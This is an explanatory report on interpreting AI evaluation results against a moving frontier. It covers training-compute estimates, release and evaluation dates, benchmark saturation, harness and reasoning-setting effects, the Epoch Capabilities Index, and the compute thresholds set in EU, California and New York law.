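# Reading AI evaluations against a moving frontier: training compute, release timing, benchmark saturation and frontier lag

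## What has to be known about the frontier before a score can be read?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations of language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce a number, such as the percentage of exam questions the model answered correctly. Both models and tests go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, finds that standard tests tend to stop separating the strongest models within one to three years. Several organisations therefore keep public records of which models existed on which date, how strong they were and how much computation went into them. Readers can use these records to compare an old score with the frontier at the time, meaning the most capable models on that date.

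Suppose a paper reports that "Model X scored 62% on test Y". The model, the test and the number are invented. What a reader may conclude from the sentence depends on five facts that it leaves out:

- Which version the testers ran. The company may sell a small, cheap Model X and a large one, and may have revised both since launch. A result for the small one is weak evidence about the large one.
- When they ran it. If the tests took place in January and the reader finds the paper in December, the company may have replaced the model in the meantime.
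- In what configuration. If the testers allowed one attempt and no tools, Model X can probably do better than 62%.
- How strong the best model was on that day. If it scored 64%, Model X was close to the best result available, and its failures may well be failures of AI systems in general. If it scored 95%, the same failures mostly concern one weaker model.
- Whether the test still separated strong models. If a dozen models of plainly different ability all score between 60% and 64%, perhaps because the remaining questions contain errors, then 62% does not show where Model X stands among them.

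### The vocabulary of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that many models can take the same test. Benchmarks vary enormously in difficulty, even within one subject. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on the private questions of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The model's settings were the same both times.

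Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a reasoning setting controls how much of this work they do. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, has published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five settings. On the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 57 at the highest setting, 55 at each of the next two, 52 at medium and 43 at low. A score labeled only "GPT-6 Astra" could come from any of these five settings.

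The harness is the software around the model during a test: the prompts, the tools, the handling of memory, the limits on time and length, and the scoring. It can affect a score more than the reasoning setting does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules a model has to work out as it goes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra reached 99.9% on it with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral standard harness. The lower score is the better guide for comparing Astra with another company's model, because the software around both models is then the same, while the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can achieve with software that suits it.

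Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, reasoning settings, tools and repeated attempts. It matters most for showing that a model *cannot* do something, because a failure after little elicitation is only weak evidence of inability.

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model that the provider says it will not alter. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer version without any change by the user. If Model X had the snapshot name "model-x-2026-03-01" and the alias "model-x", two teams that used the alias, one in April and one in September, might have tested different systems. A full label has to include more than the commercial name, which identifies only the model. Epoch's identifier gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium also includes the snapshot date and the reasoning setting.

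A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. For the largest models, the total exceeds 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.

### Three dates

A published result has at least three dates: the day the provider released the model, the day the testers ran it (the evaluation date), and the day their study appeared. The model's distance from the frontier can differ a great deal from one date to another.

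Suppose Model X scores 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The dates for Model X in the table below are invented, but the leaders and their scores come from Epoch's record of the ECI frontier.

| Event | Date | Days since release | Highest ECI on that date | Model X's distance |
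|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Model X | 20 November 2025 | 0 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | about 0 points |
| Evaluation | 10 February 2026 | 82 | 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | about 3 points |
| Publication of the study | 15 July 2026 | 237 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | about 9.5 points |

Model X was level with the world's best model on release day and slightly behind the best when the testers ran it. By the time readers saw the result, the gap was 9.5 points, or about eight months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for the period since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The testers' choice of model accounts for 3 of those points. The rest built up while they analysed the results and prepared the paper, so a reader who compares only the release and publication dates would blame the testers for too much of the gap.

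The ECI scores in the table come from a later calculation, so someone who looked up the leader in February 2026 would have seen somewhat different decimals. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive and warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

Release dates are also less exact than they look. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "over the coming days", so its release date depends on which users are counted. An older entry in Epoch AI's table is labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" but has a release date of 25 January 2024. Differences of this size hardly matter over a year, but they can change which model led in a particular week.

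### Which model is at the frontier?

People use "the frontier" to mean at least three things: the publicly available models with the highest score on a capability index, the models trained with the most compute, or the models with the best result on one test. In September 2026 these definitions referred to different models.

On 16 September Epoch AI published ECI scores for the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's Astra first at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The largest training run that Epoch lists as known belongs to a much older model, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. Its ECI is only 146.9, about 19 points below Astra's.

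Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so it would be surprising if no model had exceeded Grok 4 in the following fourteen months. None is known to have done so, probably because information about newer models is lacking. For example, Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size.

The leading model also varied between individual tests. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the French business site Journal du Net, put Fable 5.1 ahead by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, when the models could use tools. Astra led by 64.6% to 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research work. The two were nearly equal on OSWorld 2, which tests the operation of a computer, with Astra at 72.6% and Fable 5.1 at 72.9%. The site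 found that OpenAI and Anthropic had run few of their tests under identical conditions, so it kept only results with comparable protocols and added four independent benchmarks.

The leading model also differed by field. Epoch calculates versions of its index for mathematics and for software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. A software engineering score of 167 means that a model performs on those benchmarks as Epoch would expect of a model with a general ECI of 167. Lee reported a record mathematics score of 170 for Astra, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering with 167 to Astra's 164. The model at the top of the general index was therefore not the obvious one to test in a study of how well AI systems write code.

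The overall lead of two points is small compared with the uncertainty in these scores. In Epoch AI's frontier table, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of 6.5 points. The lead in software engineering is better supported because it fits an older pattern. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models did better on software engineering benchmarks than their general scores would suggest. But that lead depends on which software engineering tests are included. In Journal du Net's table, Astra was narrowly ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work at a computer's command line, by 57.9% to 55.8%, and was also ahead on a ranking of web development.

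The choice of tests affects general indexes as well. Artificial Analysis published three editions of its Intelligence Index within about a week that September, and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster, followed the two leaders through them:

| Edition | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Change to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | (edition in use at Astra's launch) |
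| v4.2 | 55 | 57 | New evaluations added; GPQA Diamond removed because it was saturated |
| v4.3 | 53 | 53 | Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA added |

Both models' scores fell, and Astra closed a five-point gap, because the company had changed the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that Astra led on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA, the two tests added in v4.3, which helps explain why the last two points of the gap disappeared. The changes may well have improved the index. There is good reason to drop a saturated benchmark, where the top models score so near the ceiling that small differences no longer reliably show which is stronger. Still, a score of 53 on the Intelligence Index can't be compared with a score of 61 unless both come with an edition number.

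By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models, and the leading model still varied by field. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named those two as the top models on Epoch's index. Hong tested them and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

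All of these rankings cover models that outsiders can use, and companies may hold stronger ones. Live Science mentions that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A public ranking shows the frontier available to customers and independent researchers, which is usually the right comparison for a published study, but it is a less reliable guide to what companies have internally.

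### Who records what

No single dataset covers all of this. Epoch AI's AI Models database describes more than 3,200 machine learning systems from 1950 to the present. It lists their training compute, number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), training data size, cost and hardware where Epoch can find or estimate them. Epoch's separate benchmark data hold models' scores on more than 40 evaluations, and the ECI combines such scores into one number for each model that has at least four of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a given success rate. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of that length when the index began. Artificial Analysis publishes its own index, with separate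 results for different reasoning settings and figures for cost and speed. Arena asks people to compare models' answers and turns their votes into ratings like those used in chess. Epoch leaves such ratings out of the ECI, which needs scores between 0 and 1. Providers' own notices give models' release and withdrawal dates. Readers of a published study depend on the researchers to have recorded the evaluation date and the exact snapshot and settings.

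## What does a model's training compute say about it?

Outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute from a few facts about how the developer built it, even before anyone has tested the model. This is one reason governments have written amounts of compute into law. Researchers also sort models into compute classes, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, as a rough guide to how advanced they are, though this works well only for some comparisons. The developers of many leading closed models of 2026 have not published enough to support a firm estimate of their training compute.

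### Two ways to estimate it

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2 operations per parameter. Training adds a backward calculation that works out how to change each parameter, and this costs about 4 more. The total is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

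Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer trains on the same data more than once, the token count includes every pass.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Entering all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model one class too high.

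Even for simpler models, the formula is an approximation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, counts the operations of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 if it includes all 213 million parameters. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, because the computer looks these values up without doing any multiplication with them.

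The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%. Its example is ImageGPT, an image model for which OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. It prefers to count operations when it can, because utilisation is usually a guess.

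Outsiders may hear only about the chips used to train a closed model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reported that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gave a training time of 90 to 120 days. A Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Ninety days at 30% utilisation would give about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and 120 days at 50% would give about 1.3 × 10^27. Both estimates could double if OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

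These inputs are weak, because Infobae's article gives no source for the training time and OpenAI may have used some of the chips for other work. The estimate is too uncertain to show how Astra's training run compared with Grok 4's, the largest that Epoch lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But if the press figures are even roughly right, Astra's training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP, since 90 days at only 10% utilisation would come to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

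### How wide are the errors?

Each record in Epoch's database has a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% interval. The table applies the three labels to a hypothetical estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the middle of its class.

| Label | Error in either direction | Range around 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Typical reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 | The developer reported the details, or only utilisation is a guess |
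| Likely | 10× | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 | Another important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31× | about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 | Chips and training time are themselves rough guesses |

Only the Confident estimate stays inside the class. A Speculative estimate could be off by more than a full class in either direction. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because it rests on second-hand reports about hardware and training duration. Each label covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects whichever is least certain, so the compute figure may be more certain than its label indicates.

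When Epoch AI knows too little about either a model's design or its hardware, it sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that would match the unknown model's score. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true value.

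These figures help in judging the size of a training run, but they can't be used as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because they were estimated from those scores. Epoch warns researchers to exclude them from such analyses and records the estimation method for each model so that researchers can identify them.

Two estimates can also differ because they count different things. Epoch's total includes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the training of any earlier model the developer used as a component. Epoch records later fine-tuning separately. It counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally, although chips can do far more low-precision operations in the same time.

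### A frontier that grows fivefold a year

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At fivefold growth, it doubles every 5.2 months. "Frontier" here means models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI finds that training compute for these models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

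At this rate, a model trained with as much compute as any other at its release has a tenth of the frontier's compute after about 1.43 years, or 17 months, because 5^1.43 ≈ 10. The time is 20 months at the low end of the interval (4× a year) and 15 months at the high end (6×). Two years and ten months after release, the model has about a hundredth of the frontier's compute. Each compute class spans a factor of ten, so the model falls another class behind the frontier roughly every year and a half.

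This distance is measured in compute, and the most capable models have not followed the compute trend closely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5× a year would have meant about 56 times as much. Developers trained much larger models in that period, but the largest were often not the best.

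The trend is also harder to check after Grok 4. Growth of 5× a year from its release in July 2025 implies a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but no run that large appears in the public record. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported up to mid-2025 but closer to an extrapolation for the year after.

Growth in compute may also slow if training runs stop getting longer. Developers have increased compute by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4× a year and has contributed about a third of the increase since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer that started later could use better hardware and methods. Epoch's central estimate is that frontier runs would reach that limit in 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster.

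Anyone who uses the "frontier" label from these datasets should check which edition it comes from, because the definition can change. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by compute at release. By October 2026, it had narrowed this to the top five, so a model that ranked seventh would have lost the label.

### How many models are above 10^26 FLOP?

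In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. A notable model is one that advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations or users, was expensive to train or was historically important. This central projection extrapolated from past growth in training compute and in the number of models. A conservative scenario, in which investment stalls, gave about 10 models, and an aggressive scenario gave about 80.

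The published count is much lower. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, with entries up to mid-2025. Only two of them have estimates above 10^26, Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Counting Grok 4 brings the total to three. Claude Opus 4 may be below 10^26, because Epoch's explanation of that entry gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Much of the gap between the three models and the projected 30 may exist because developers have not disclosed their training compute. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included these eight because of their performance and their developers' resources, but it could not estimate their training compute from their scores. They are reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer, so their scores are a less reliable guide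 to training compute. Any of the eight might exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also found 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

The count misses some models. A developer may train a model and keep it private, or announce it long after training ended. Developers release other models without any technical details. Of about 70 notable base models in 2023, Epoch had compute estimates for only 44. Smaller models are more likely to be excluded as not notable, but this hardly matters near the frontier.

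The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch counts new training runs. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch treats the two as one model. Counting every version that a company sells would give a higher total from the same training runs.

These gaps are uneven across developers. Llama 3.1 405B has an exact entry because Meta published its size and data. For closed models, outsiders often have to work from the number of chips the company owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers. Such estimates can put an upper limit on the compute a company could have used for a model, but they don't show how it divided its chips between training, experiments and customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the full database at more than 3,700 models in November 2026,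 but adding entries does not supply the facts that developers leave undisclosed.

### Fixed lines in law

AI rules in the EU, California and New York use three training-compute thresholds. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (2024) sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models add another at 10^23 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP. The last column of the table compares each threshold with Grok 4's training compute.

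| Line | Where | What it triggers | Distance below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU | A model that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. | 5,000× |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. | 50× |
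| 10^26 FLOP | California | The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. | 5× |
| 10^26 FLOP | New York | Large developers must publish their safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. | 5× |

The EU considers more than compute at each of its thresholds. A model above 10^23 FLOP that can do only one narrow task may fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

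The laws also define total training compute in their own ways. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The recitals of the AI Act include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. An estimate from Epoch's database can therefore show that a model is probably above a legal threshold, but a company whose model is near the threshold needs to calculate the total using the law's definition.

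As the frontier moves, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had found more than 30 such models by June 2025, with about two new ones a month during 2024. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars by then. Many more models have passed 10^23 FLOP. More than 40 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and by May 2025 at least 324 models had probably exceeded that threshold. It now separates general-purpose models from small or specialised ones, and exceeding it is almost no evidence that a model is near the frontier.

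The American threshold of 10^26 started close to the frontier, but it will fall behind in the same way. Grok 3, the first model known to have passed it, came out in February 2025. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they reached 10^27 around December 2025, just before California's law took effect. In Epoch AI's central projection, more than 200 notable models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would need either more staff or a threshold that rises over time. The EU's 2024 law and California's 2025 law both leave room for raising the threshold, since the European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year.

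### Does more compute mean a more capable model?

More compute means more capability when models differ greatly in compute and little in anything else. The Llama 3 models come close to meeting this condition. Meta released eight text-only models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so its methods had little time to improve between releases. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post, used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, then extended the trend to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming it had ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the trend.

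The assumed factor of ten is a weak point. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only about three times its figure for GPT-4, and apparently derived that number from benchmark scores. The difference between the two figures is within the error of Epoch's method, so they don't refute the post's conclusion, but they show that a single closed model is weak evidence.

Epoch's test of that method is better evidence. Epoch hid the known compute of models between about 7 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated it from their scores, and usually came within a factor of two or three. The estimates could not have been this close unless scores and compute rose together across that range. However, Epoch included only models at least as efficient as Llama 3 and left out reasoning models, which removed cases where the relationship is looser.

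GPT-5 is the clearest such case. Each earlier generation of GPT used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Instead, it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. It also scored about three points higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although Grok 4 probably used more compute than either GPT model.

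In its newsletter article on the two models, Epoch AI attributes this to a change in which stage of training benefits most from compute. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves and solves problems. Then developers learned to train models to reason, largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training could be matched for $22 million in total. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

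OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The authors think the company lacked the time, post-training data and spare compute for experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner. They expected the exception to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the press figures for GPT-6 Astra are right, it used several times more.

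The case shows that a model trained with less compute can perform better when the difference in training methods is larger than the difference in compute, though compute still matters. Reinforcement learning also makes the usual estimate of training compute less reliable. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens is simple to apply to pre-training, where a developer may publish the number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large numbers of attempts, and companies rarely report how many. That omission mattered little when post-training was 1% of the total, but one estimate is that compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon become a large part of the total.

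As methods improve, developers also need less compute to reach a fixed result. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI uses a central estimate of 3× a year for its growth, with an interval from 2× to 6×. Estimates in the studies that Epoch AI considered in its projection ranged from 1.8× to 5.3×.

This spread becomes large within a couple of years. Suppose a developer needed 10^26 FLOP to reach some level of ability in 2024. At 3× a year, another developer could reach it in 2026 with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 2× a year it would need 2.5 × 10^25, and at 6× only 2.8 × 10^24. The newer model would have the same ability but be one or two classes lower.

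Legal compute thresholds also become outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that first required 10^26 FLOP will require less than 10^25 after about 25 months. A fixed threshold therefore starts to miss some models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while also covering more and more ordinary ones.

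Distillation can have the same effect much faster. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a small one, which may then perform far better than its own training compute would suggest. Researchers haven't settled whether the small model's total should include the large model's training compute. Leaving it out makes the small model look remarkably efficient. But if it is included for several small models trained from the same large one, adding up their totals would count the large training run several times.

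A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses while answering. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the Artificial Analysis index span 14 points across its reasoning settings. These settings all use the same trained model, so its training compute class can't explain any of that spread.

### Which comparisons does a compute class support?

Compute comparisons are safest between models from the same developer and period that are far apart in compute. Llama 3.1 8B used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. A reader who knew only this could expect the larger model to do better on most demanding tests. A reader could expect the same, with less confidence, for two models from different companies that came out in the same year and are two classes apart, as long as both are reasoning models or neither is.

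Compute also helps describe which models a study covered. If researchers in 2026 tested only models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, their results are little direct evidence about models trained at the scale of Grok 4. Compute also gives a first idea of an untested model. This is the strongest argument for using it in law, since a developer knows its chips and schedule before training ends and can prepare for the duties that will apply. Evaluators can also use it to decide which new models to test first.

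Training compute can't be used to rank models within the same compute class. The error of a Confident estimate is about as wide as the class, and differences in method can easily matter more than a factor of two or three in compute. Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI estimated at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, used more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25, but Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best models from competing companies.

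Comparing training compute across years requires a correction for efficiency gains, and the size of that correction is uncertain. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a 2026 model trained with 10^25 FLOP corresponds to a 2024 model trained with about 9 × 10^25, but the plausible range is 4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26. A low compute class also does not show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, because distillation or specialised training may have produced that ability with little compute. Only a test with serious elicitation is good evidence of whether the model has it.

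A study that sorts models by training compute and leaves out those without an estimate will tend to drop recent closed models, many of them among the strongest available. The highest-compute group left may then consist mostly of older models and ones whose developers publish details, so a weak result in that group could simply reflect the models' age. A careful study lists models without estimates separately and gives the method, confidence label and date beside each compute figure it reports.

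## How are models placed on one capability scale?

Training compute is too rough a guide for ranking models, so comparisons across years depend on test scores. But models from different years rarely have scores on the same useful tests. A test that challenged the best models of 2023 is trivial for those of 2026, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test that challenges today's models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together.

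### Linking models that never took the same test

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index and describes it as stitching benchmarks together. Two models that took none of the same tests can still be compared if other models' results link their tests.

Mistral 7B, a small downloadable model from 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath. The two models share no test in the data that Epoch AI published for three mathematics tests. But GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and only 1% on a mock school mathematics competition, so the competition must be much harder than GSM8K. GPT-5 scored 87% on that competition but 25% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder still. Mistral 7B's 54% is therefore a far weaker result than GPT-5's 25%, and the index puts Mistral 7B at 112 and GPT-5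 at 150.

A formula turns this reasoning into numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability score, its ECI, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point as capability increases.

ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. The table applies the formula to two pairs of models, where the models in each pair are two points apart.

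| ECI of the two models | Expected on ARC-AGI | Gap | Expected on WeirdML | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 and 146 | 42.7% and 53.1% | 10.4 points | 47.2% and 51.2% | 4.0 points |
| 164 and 166 | 98.0% and 98.7% | 0.7 points | 81.6% and 83.9% | 2.3 points |

ARC-AGI separates the weaker pair of models well but barely separates the stronger pair. WeirdML distinguishes models less sharply in the middle of its range, but it still distinguishes them somewhat over a wider range of capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

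Real scores also scatter around the expected value. Epoch estimates this noise separately for each test, and in its model the noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. Epoch's starting assumption is that, on a test with typical noise, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points for scores near 50% and about 2.8 points for scores near 98%. If such a test had ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, the expected scores of the models at 144 and 146 would differ by about one standard deviation. Those of the models at 164 and 166 would differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a single run could easily put them in the wrong order. Ranking them requires harder tests, and models that took both the old and new tests link the results on one scale.

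### Estimating everything at once

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues started from 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and searched for the single set of values that best reproduced them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current method, which is Bayesian. The software collects several thousand sets of values that are plausible given the scores, and a model's ECI is its average capability across those sets. The published 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the model's capability estimates.

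The software receives no release dates, developers' names or compute estimates. The method therefore doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better, and researchers can use the results to test whether they are.

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Expected scores would stay the same if Epoch added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch therefore has to choose a scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every plausible set. These two anchor models have no interval, and any other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

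Uncertainty therefore tends to grow with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-5.1, which is half a point below GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while the interval for Claude Fable 5 is about 6.5 points wide. These intervals come from refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data, not from the Bayesian method, but the anchors work the same way in both. Neighbouring models share some of this uncertainty. If the scale above 150 is slightly too stretched, the scores of all the recent leaders are too high, but their order may still be right, so overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are tied.

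To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a looser rule that requires only four benchmark results. The stricter version matters because extreme scores provide little information. For example, GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock competition would not count towards its four. Once a model qualifies, the index includes all its scores, even the extreme ones.

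The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original paper, and some of the company's researchers co-authored it. Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculation.

### How fast does the frontier rise?

Epoch AI measured the trend by drawing straight lines through the scores of models that set a new record on release. The line for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14 points a year. The line for the ten models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

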